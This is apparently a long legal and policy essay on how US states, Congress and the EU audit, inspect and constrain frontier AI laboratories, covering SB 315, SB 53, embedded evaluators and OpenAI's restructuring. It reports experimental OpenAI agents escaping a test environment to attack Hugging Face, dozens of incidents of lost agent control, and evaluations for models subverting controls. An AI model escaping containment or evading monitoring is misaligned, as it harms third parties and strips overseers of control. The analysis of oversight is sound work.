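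A laboratory cedes varying degrees of discretion over its research to outsiders, from almost none in a compliance audit to most of it in a model evaluation. How much this matters depends on how the results are used. If the evaluator only publishes a report, the laboratory can disagree and carry on, but if the right to sell the model depends on the result, researchers will start working towards the evaluator's tests, much as schools teach to an exam.

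METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done both of the more demanding kinds of check with companies' agreement. METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then issued an updated review that accounted for changes it expected in the public version. METR apparently influenced what Anthropic published about its own model, though it had no legal power to require changes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using each company's most capable internal models.

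A compliance audit can turn into an adequacy review. If a framework promises "robust" safeguards, the auditor has to decide what counts as robust. A developer can prevent this by promising only things that anyone can check, such as a specific score on a named test. That makes the audit simpler, but it also gives companies a reason to leave out the commitments that are hardest to measure.

### The Illinois audit

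The audit in Illinois's SB 315 is mainly a compliance audit. Large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The audit covers only one section of the act, which deals with the framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk and misleading statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, although a law-firm summary on Mondaq describes the audit as covering the whole act. An auditor would check whether a company followed its own plan for handling incidents, but would not have to check whether it told the state on time.

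The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who know frontier safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists.

These independence rules leave gaps. The act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a firm with a large consulting contract from the developer could also audit it. The act also does not stop a developer from keeping the same auditor indefinitely. Congress addressed both problems for financial audits in 2002, after Arthur Andersen had approved Enron's accounts while earning consulting fees from the company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit and made the lead partners rotate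 every five years.

Auditors may see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including the unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may make them work on its premises, restrict copying and note-taking, and bind them to confidentiality. In their report, auditors must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend ways to improve compliance. They must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. An auditor could therefore report that the head of safety has no power to delay a release, which is a judgment about the company's management and not its scientific methods.

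Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy that it has redacted itself, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. The act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public-records requests, but it does not clearly entitle officials to obtain them. An attorney general who suspected that a developer had hidden a bad finding might have to use other legal powers to see it.

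An unfavourable audit carries no penalty in itself. But breaking its own framework is a separate violation for a developer, and the auditor's report could become the state's best evidence of it. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer a lenient auditor, and the act does little to stop them from choosing one.

The law firm Akerman, writing before the governor signed SB 315, described the industry as divided. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations", and the Computer and Communications Industry Association complained that Illinois had neither standards nor qualified evaluators. TechNet's objection is only partly convincing, because developers write the frameworks and can make them precise. The complaint about standards is harder to answer. The bill requires auditors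 to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accounting, a profession that has spent decades writing such standards. Frontier AI has nothing comparable. Somebody will have to write standards for it, and they may end up influencing how laboratories test their models, which the legislature avoided doing.

According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, California passed two laws in 2026 that create a public registry of AI auditors, bar unregistered auditors from working, and require a state agency to convene groups to set standards. Neither law requires frontier developers to commission audits. Virginia directed a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. Since several frontier developers have their headquarters in California, an auditor working under Illinois law may also need to register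 in California.

### Federal licensing of auditors

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The audit requirement is in section 112, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Large frontier developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization" approved by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In Illinois, by contrast, developers can pick any competent firm.

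Licensing auditors protects against unqualified or captive ones, but it also lets officials influence how auditors work, because an auditor that wants to keep its licence will pay attention to what the licensing agency considers good testing.

The draft's audits may also cover more than compliance. Cybersecurity Dive describes them as checks on the bill's transparency requirements, which would make them much like Illinois's. But the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the defined terms. If auditors had to decide whether a company had reached an acceptable level, they would be doing an adequacy review, and the definition of "acceptable" would be the most important part of the section.

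Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced one part of the draft as a bill, which had not become law by early December 2026. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill includes independent audits. The June draft would also restrict state legislation for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois law already allows for federal rules. The state's emergency agency can designate federal rules with equivalent audits and incident reporting, and developers may then choose to comply with those instead. A developer that does so and breaks the federal rules also violates Illinois law, so the state attorney general could enforce federal standards that the federal government was not enforcing.

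### The European Commission's power to test models

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model, but only after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office may check whether the provider has met its obligations if the documents it has already requested are insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a warning from its scientific advisory panel.

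The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may request access through a programming interface, which software ordinarily uses to send questions to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusal. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

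An investigation of systemic risk under this article is a full model evaluation, since officials choose the danger, the test and the standard. No American law gives a state agency comparable power over frontier models. Such an investigation may still disturb a laboratory's research less than a strict adequacy review would. An adequacy reviewer tells the company's scientists that their methods are wrong, while Commission experts who test a finished model add their own findings to the company's, and its scientists can keep using the methods they prefer.

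Source code is the more sensitive part, because the code and records from training can reveal the company's secrets and research plans. The code for running a model reveals little about why it behaves as it does. The requirement to give reasons offers some protection, since a request for a model's safety filters would be easy to connect to a stated risk of cyberattacks, but a request for everything the company had written that year would not. A provider can also challenge a decision in the EU courts.

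### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Two companies voluntarily give some outsiders deeper access than SB 315 will require. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

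On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them during training, testing and internal use at OpenAI, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

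The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. METR's come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Apollo's come from its own account, the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (which quotes the two organisations at length), and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

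| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| **Access** | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| **Off limits** | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
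| **Redactions** | Anthropic can require narrowly defined ones but cannot veto findings | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| **Evaluator's reply** | May publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides | May explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can meet. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that interviews are how outsiders find their blind spots, and that no assessor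 can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Anthropic gives METR better terms than its other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors disclose them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often accept a similar delay so that a company can repair a flaw before criminals learn of it. The case for delay is weaker when assessors find that the company misjudged a risk, because publishing that finding gives an attacker little to use.

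There is also no settled system for funding independent evaluation, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The company said that it and Accenture, a consulting firm that will also evaluate its models, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Illinois will probably have to decide before 2028 whether such a joint commitment counts as a "financial interest" under SB 315.

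Even auditors with good access may have too much material to review properly. After OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and another researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. An annual auditor who has to read a year of logs on the developer's premises, perhaps without copying any, would have the same difficulty.

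These arrangements raise few constitutional problems because the companies consented to them, but they last only as long as the agreements do. To make them permanent, a legislature would have to compel access, and a company could then object.

### When an inspector needs a warrant

Akerman expected challenges to SB 315 over compelled speech, vague wording and interstate commerce, and thought the act would probably survive all of them. Mandatory inspections would also raise a Fourth Amendment issue, because the amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects business premises as well as homes. An inspector normally needs a warrant if the owner does not consent. Warrants for routine safety inspections are easy to get, because a judge can issue one without evidence of a violation if the business falls under a reasonable inspection plan.

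The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers inspected Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn. State law required him to hold a licence, keep a record of his vehicles and let officers inspect both the record and the yard. He had neither licence nor record, and the officers found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search because people who enter a heavily regulated trade can expect less privacy. Such inspections are allowed only if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry, inspecting without warrants is necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute limits inspectors' discretion enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant.

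*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the exception for closely regulated industries. A city ordinance made hotels show their guest records to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court struck it down by five votes to four because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The city argued that hotels were closely regulated. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the Court had recognised only four such industries, namely liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. She found that licences and hygiene rules did not make hotels closely regulated, and that running a hotel posed no clear and significant risk to the public.

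A state could argue more convincingly that frontier AI is a closely regulated industry than Los Angeles did for hotels, because the state's AI laws address a risk of mass death. The industry's newness would not disqualify it. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court pointed out that if only a long history of regulation counted, nuclear power could never qualify. But the Court also looks for pervasive regulation, and the state laws mostly require documents. The state would also struggle to show that unannounced inspections are necessary. Junkyard inspectors need surprise because a thief can strip a car overnight, but a laboratory cannot retrain a frontier model that quickly, although it could delete logs. After *Patel*, a court would probably decide that frontier AI does not yet qualify. That could change if a legislature later added licences and detailed technical rules,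 so rules that reduce a developer's control over its methods might also weaken its protection from unannounced inspections.

For most purposes a government could avoid the problem by using a subpoena, which the company can contest before a judge. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained the University of Pennsylvania's tenure files this way.

The Fourth Amendment can apply to SB 315's audits even though private auditors conduct them. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules required or strongly encouraged them. Illinois still has a good defence. The developer picks the auditor and sets the security rules, and no one can enter by force. If the developer refuses access, the state can impose a penalty only by suing, which gives the company a hearing before it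 pays anything, an opportunity the hotel owners in Los Angeles did not have.

### The viewpoint audit at Harvard

The Fourth Amendment restricts how officials get access to an institution. Limits on what an auditor may then judge come mostly from the First Amendment, and the federal government tested those limits at Harvard in 2025.

On 11 April 2025, three federal agencies sent Harvard a list of conditions for keeping its research funding. One was an audit of "viewpoint diversity" among students, faculty, staff and leaders. Harvard had to hire an outside auditor whom the government accepted as competent and acting in good faith. Each department had to be diverse individually, and any that failed would have to hire a "critical mass" of new faculty with other views. Harvard refused, and the government froze about $2.2 billion in grants.

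Judge Allison Burroughs of the federal district court in Boston ruled for Harvard on 3 September 2025. She held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, attached unconstitutional conditions to its money, and ignored the procedures that civil rights law requires before an agency cuts funding. The government's stated reason was antisemitism on campus. Burroughs agreed that Harvard had tolerated antisemitism for too long, but she found that only one of the letter's ten conditions concerned it, while most concerned ideology and teaching. The government appealed to the First Circuit in December 2025. Her ruling addressed the whole set of demands and the punishment for refusing them, so it does not make every compulsory audit of a university unlawful.

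The Harvard audit and the one in SB 315 use a similar procedure, in which the institution hires an outsider to examine records and write a report, but their criteria differ. A safety auditor compares a company's conduct with its plan, or tests whether a model can cause physical harm, and the answer does not depend on what the researchers believe. Harvard's auditor would have had to sort scholars by opinion and decide which opinions were missing. No experiment could show that an economics department had enough variety of opinion. The remedy would then have replaced the university's own criteria for choosing teachers, which the Supreme Court found the government had not done in the Pennsylvania case.

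Nobody has proposed that frontier safety laws require audits of whether an AI laboratory's safety team employs enough people who think the dangers are exaggerated, but a review of whether a developer's safety framework is adequate could move towards this by accident. Experts disagree widely about how likely a model is to escape human control. If a government-licensed reviewer failed every framework that rated the danger low, developers would in effect have to claim it was higher to pass. A legislature could reduce that risk by having reviewers assess the quality of a developer's tests and reasoning, and by letting a company pass when it reaches an unpopular conclusion on good evidence.

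## Enforcing a company's own safety commitments and charitable purpose

A state can control a laboratory's conduct without dictating it by letting the laboratory write its own promises and penalising it for breaking them. California's SB 53 does this with safety frameworks. Charity law has long done something similar by allowing an attorney general to hold a charity to the purpose its founders gave it, although the state could not have chosen that purpose for them. OpenAI is subject to both kinds of law, and by late 2026 people had tried to use them against it more often than against any other company.

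### How SB 53 makes a promise binding

The most important duty that SB 53 attaches to a framework is the duty to comply with it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that two named executives will sign off on every release, and then releases a model with only one signature. It has broken the law even if the model is harmless and no other rule requires two signatures. If it then announces that both executives signed, it has probably broken the law again, because the act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance.

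Under the act's text, as published by the California Legislature, a statement does not break the law if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework may escape liability for what it said about its compliance but still be liable for failing to comply.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. The legislature cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, which barely qualifies as large, the new maximum is 0.2% of that revenue. The act does not explain how to count violations, so a safeguard that was missing for 90 days could be one violation or 90.

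Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) notes that SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, would have imposed larger penalties and required developers to take steps against misuse of their models. SB 53 requires a developer to take a particular precaution only if the developer has promised to.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first prominent allegation that a company had broken its framework came about five weeks after the act took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required models with that rating to have special safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and similar behaviour. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated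 California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, although the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests.

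The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy and should have clarified any ambiguous rule before releasing it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and California had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December.

A court would first have to decide whose reading of the framework counts. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI. But when a statute imposes a penalty, they tend to want fair notice of what it prohibits, which would help OpenAI. SB 53 combines the two, since the company writes the rule and the state attaches the penalty. The duty to comply would mean little if courts always accepted the company's reading, but lawyers would advise companies to promise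 less if courts always adopted the strictest plausible one.

The autonomy question is harder because a judge would have to decide whether OpenAI's substitute tests were good enough. Enforcing even a company's own framework can therefore require a court to judge scientific methods.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California's largest case against a frontier developer relies on older laws. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm, OpenAI Group PBC, over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by experimental OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, and that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly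 disclosed only 27. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these incidents are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. SB 53 fit the attack itself poorly because its duty to report a loss of control applies only if someone dies or is hurt, and no injuries were reported at Hugging Face. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so the state can use it to rely on breaches of other statutes, potentially including SB 53.

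In part of the case, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant monitoring, while failing to follow its internal policies. This claim resembles SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but the penalties work differently. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 violations.

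The nuisance claim does not depend on anything OpenAI promised. According to International Business Times UK, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. To accept this, a judge would have to weigh the value of a research method against its danger, and an order to abate the nuisance could then prescribe how OpenAI runs its experiments. The state could justify such an order because the experiments allegedly damaged someone else's computers, and the law does not let researchers destroy other people's property for the sake of an experiment. But it could not defend the order by saying that OpenAI chose the rule.

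OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singled out the company over a problem every major laboratory had found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. The complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by handing over little beyond public material and redacted messages.

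Private groups can't sue for SB 53's penalties, but they can use the Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property. Four nonprofits did so four days before Bonta. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses.

### Weakening a framework

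A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The act does not prohibit changes that weaken the framework, and no official has to approve the justification.

The act also does not clearly settle which version of a framework binds a company during the 30 days it has to publish a change. Suppose a framework requires outside testing before each release. On 3 May the company deletes that requirement, on 4 May it releases an untested model, and on 2 June it publishes the change. The company would argue that it complied with the framework in force on 4 May. The state would answer that the public version was still binding, since the act requires companies to comply with the same document they publish.

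Developers changed their frameworks several times in 2025, before the act applied. In April, OpenAI added a clause letting it adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and make sure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracked, because OpenAI planned to handle it through its usage policies and rules for model behaviour. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September.

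Anthropic narrowed a security standard in May 2025 so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. In February 2026, with SB 53 in force, Anthropic made a much larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped its unilateral commitment to pause the training of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, arguing that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while less careful ones continued. It replaced the commitment with regular risk reports, public safety goals and a narrower promise about when it would delay development.

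Anthropic's reason is serious, and a law that held the company to its old pledge would have forced it to follow a strategy it had come to consider harmful. But a promise that lapses when competitors behave badly gives the public little protection during a race, when the public needs it most.

It is also unclear whether SB 53 covered the pledge. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the act and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy, which could go beyond what the law required. A company can thus comply with the act through a modest framework and make more ambitious commitments in a voluntary policy. Breaking the voluntary policy may still be deceptive, but it does not automatically violate SB 53. Legislators might regret this arrangement, but without it companies would have less reason to publish ambitious goals.

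### When the state supplies the contents

Legislatures can respond to weak frameworks by setting minimum requirements for what they contain, and OpenAI itself has proposed some. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, the company asked the state to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security. It also wanted stronger protection throughout development against models that circumvent internal controls.

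A duty to monitor lets a company choose among many methods, such as human reviewers, another AI model or automatic limits on network traffic. If the legislature then required a particular monitoring system, a maximum response time and a list of behaviours that must stop an experiment, it would have written the framework that the company publishes under its own name. In practice, a framework can be considered the company's own if two competent laboratories with different views about safety could write substantially different ones and both comply. Under SB 53 they clearly can. As the list of required contents grows, the argument that the law only makes a company keep its word becomes less convincing, and the state has to defend each requirement on its merits.

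### Why an attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose

*Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) is the classic American authority on who controls an institution's purpose. The British Crown had chartered the college in 1769 to educate Native Americans and English colonists, and placed it under 12 trustees. In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature renamed it Dartmouth University, enlarged the board to 21 and created a second board of overseers with power to veto the trustees' decisions. State officials would choose the new members. The old trustees sued William Woodward, the college's former treasurer, who had sided with the state and kept the records and seal.

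The Supreme Court ruled for the trustees. Chief Justice John Marshall held that the charter was a contract, which the Constitution forbids states to impair. He rejected New Hampshire's implicit claim that a college serving the public belonged to the public. Donors had given their money for a stated purpose and expected it to last, and the usefulness of education did not turn the teachers into public officers or the gifts into state property. A government today might similarly argue that the state should direct AI laboratories because AI affects everyone. *Dartmouth* is a good answer to that argument, but not to ordinary safety regulation, which the Contract Clause generally permits.

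Marshall's colleague Joseph Story noted that a legislature could get around the ruling by reserving the power to amend a charter when it granted one. States widely adopted such clauses, so *Dartmouth* protects modern corporations much less than its fame suggests.

The trustees also can't choose a new purpose on their own. If people donate money for a lifeboat, the trustees can't sell it and open a yacht club. Nobody owns the charity, and the sailors it might rescue don't yet know they will need it, so in most states the attorney general is the one who sues on their behalf. If ships stop using the coast, a court may redirect the money to a similar purpose, but it starts from what the donors wanted, not from what the government would like.

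Enforcing a charitable purpose works well when the purpose is as clear as providing lifeboats. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. Directors could sincerely disagree about whether this requires releasing powerful models quickly or not building them. An attorney general who sued to enforce either view would be choosing a research strategy. Courts usually leave such choices to directors and ask whether they were loyal, informed and honest. An attorney general therefore has a strong case if insiders underpay for charitable assets, but a much weaker one if the complaint is that the laboratory trained the wrong model.

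### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say because OpenAI has its headquarters in California and is incorporated in Delaware, as The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* explains. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. When the restructuring closed on 28 October, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC.

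Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding. Their main terms were:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, including a halt to a model's release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it. Its chair may observe the company's board but not sit on it.
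- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

Bonta's agreement also committed OpenAI to measures protecting teenagers and to staying in California.

Neither attorney general can stop a release under these terms. They can go to court if OpenAI abolishes the committee or ignores its orders, but the committee decides which models are too dangerous. On paper this protects research judgement well, because the state enforces who decides and on what grounds, but leaves the decision to people inside the organisation. The committee may not use its power, however. The agreement also did not prevent the Hugging Face attack, which came from testing, not a release.

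It is less clear that OpenAI chose these terms freely. The mission was its own, but it did not mention a committee with power to halt releases or a ban on considering profit. OpenAI accepted those terms while two officials were deciding whether to challenge a transaction worth billions of dollars. Charity law gave the officials a legitimate reason to bargain, because the nonprofit was exchanging control rights and future profits for shares, and the public had an interest in the price. An official with the same leverage could also have asked for terms unrelated to the charity's assets, and the promise to remain in California comes fairly close to being one.

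Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, sued to enforce its charitable purpose. In March 2025 federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring during the lawsuit, finding it uncertain whether his donations had created a charitable trust that he could enforce. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The outcome therefore settled little about what OpenAI's mission requires or whether the restructuring was faithful to it.

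Bonta's November suit names the Foundation as a defendant, but its caption cites neither charity law nor the 2025 agreement. He may have thought it would be easier to prove that OpenAI misled people than that it violated its charitable purpose.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation and has never been a charity. Its charter names a public benefit to pursue alongside profit, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors must balance that benefit against the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of others whom the company materially affects. If the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, a court will generally accept their decision unless no person of sound judgement would approve it.

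Delaware's public benefit corporation statute lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance profit against other interests. Those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. People whom a dangerous model might harm can't sue under the statute, and ordinarily neither can the attorney general. Shareholders can also vote to change the company's purpose, whereas a charity's directors can't vote to keep its assets for themselves. Anthropic voluntarily created an additional check, a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees elect directors.

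The investors who can enforce a company's public benefit would often gain if the company neglected it, so public benefit status gives the public weak protection and poses little threat to research freedom. An attorney general can still sue such a company for deceiving people about its safety. OpenAI Group is also a public benefit corporation, but a charity controls it, and attorneys general can enforce the charity's purpose.

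### Whose choice the state enforces

Enforcing a charitable purpose is closer to enforcing a contract than to either mandating procedure or interfering with research. It restricts the subject of an organisation's work, which a purely procedural mandate does not, but the founders chose the restriction and usually received donations or tax advantages because of it. A researcher who joins a cancer charity and wants to study another subject therefore has a complaint against the founders rather than the state.

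SB 53's framework duty is different because it requires the company to make promises. The duty remains a procedural mandate as long as the company decides what the promises say and can revise them.

OpenAI's 2025 terms are the hardest to classify. They are more specific than its mission and harder to abandon than a safety framework, so they could restrain the company more than either. Officials also shaped them more than they shaped the other commitments. With such terms, the company's agreement matters less than whether officials asked only for what its original purpose could justify. A committee that can put safety before profit passes that test fairly easily, but a demand that OpenAI study some subjects and drop others would not.

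## Approval requirements and duties to stop

California's SB 53 can penalise a developer for breaking the commitments in its safety framework, but if the framework allows it, the developer may train and release a model that its own staff consider dangerous. An *approval requirement* removes that option by barring an activity from starting or continuing until an authority approves it or it passes a stated risk test.

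Almost any safety procedure becomes an approval requirement if the law attaches a consequence to the result. Suppose a law requires a developer to run an AI agent 1,000 times in a sealed test environment and record how often it escapes. If the agent escapes twice, the developer only has to record that. If the law also forbids further work on any agent that escapes more than once, the developer must end the project after the same experiment with the same result.

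A law that makes a test result binding also tends to regulate how the test is run. An agent whose true escape rate is one in 1,000 runs would, by chance, escape at least twice in about 26% of 1,000-run tests. Someone must therefore decide how many runs are enough, how secure the test environment should be, and whether a company may repeat a test that its model failed. If the company only has to record the result, it can decide these things itself, and it matters less if another company decides differently.

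When it is unclear whether a project is too risky, a licensing law makes the company wait until an official is satisfied. A ban on "unreasonable" risk instead lets the company go ahead on its own judgment, and the state has to persuade a court that the company was wrong.

### Three points at which a law can stop work

A law can require approval before a company trains a model, uses it internally, or releases it. The table applies the four questions to each requirement.

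| Does the rule choose... | Before training | Before internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The subject?** | Yes. Nobody can study a model that does not exist | Partly. Staff can test the model but not pursue work that depends on it | Mostly no. Staff can keep studying the model |
| **The method?** | Yes. The decision depends on the training plan | Yes. Staff lose a research tool | Indirectly. Staff will work towards the required tests |
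| **The acceptable finding?** | Yes, for a forecast | Yes, for test results and a forecast | Yes, for test results and a forecast |
| **What the company publishes?** | No | No | Partly. The company may have to withhold the weights, but not its papers |

Approval before training interferes most with research, and the official has the least evidence for the decision. There is no model to test yet, so the official must judge a plan, perhaps with results from smaller models. Approval before release, like the approval of medicines, gives the official a finished product to examine. But it comes too late to prevent harm that starts inside the company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so a rule about releases would not have prevented the attack.

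### SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, would have imposed duties at all three points. It would have covered models trained using more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million.

Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to include tests for "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from certain weapons, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes, or comparably grave harms. It also had to state when the developer would shut everything down, including training. The developer had to implement the protocol as written, so the shutdown conditions it chose would in effect have become a legal duty to stop.

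The developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, and had to record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

The bill's requirements up to this point were mostly procedural, but the next was a prohibition. A developer could not use the model for those other purposes, or release it, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. A company that had run every test and filed every document could still have broken the law by releasing the model.

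The developer would not have needed official approval in advance. It would have had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after first using or releasing the model. The attorney general could then have asked a court for an injunction. If a violation caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the state could also have sought up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of compute, those limits would have been $20 million and $60 million.

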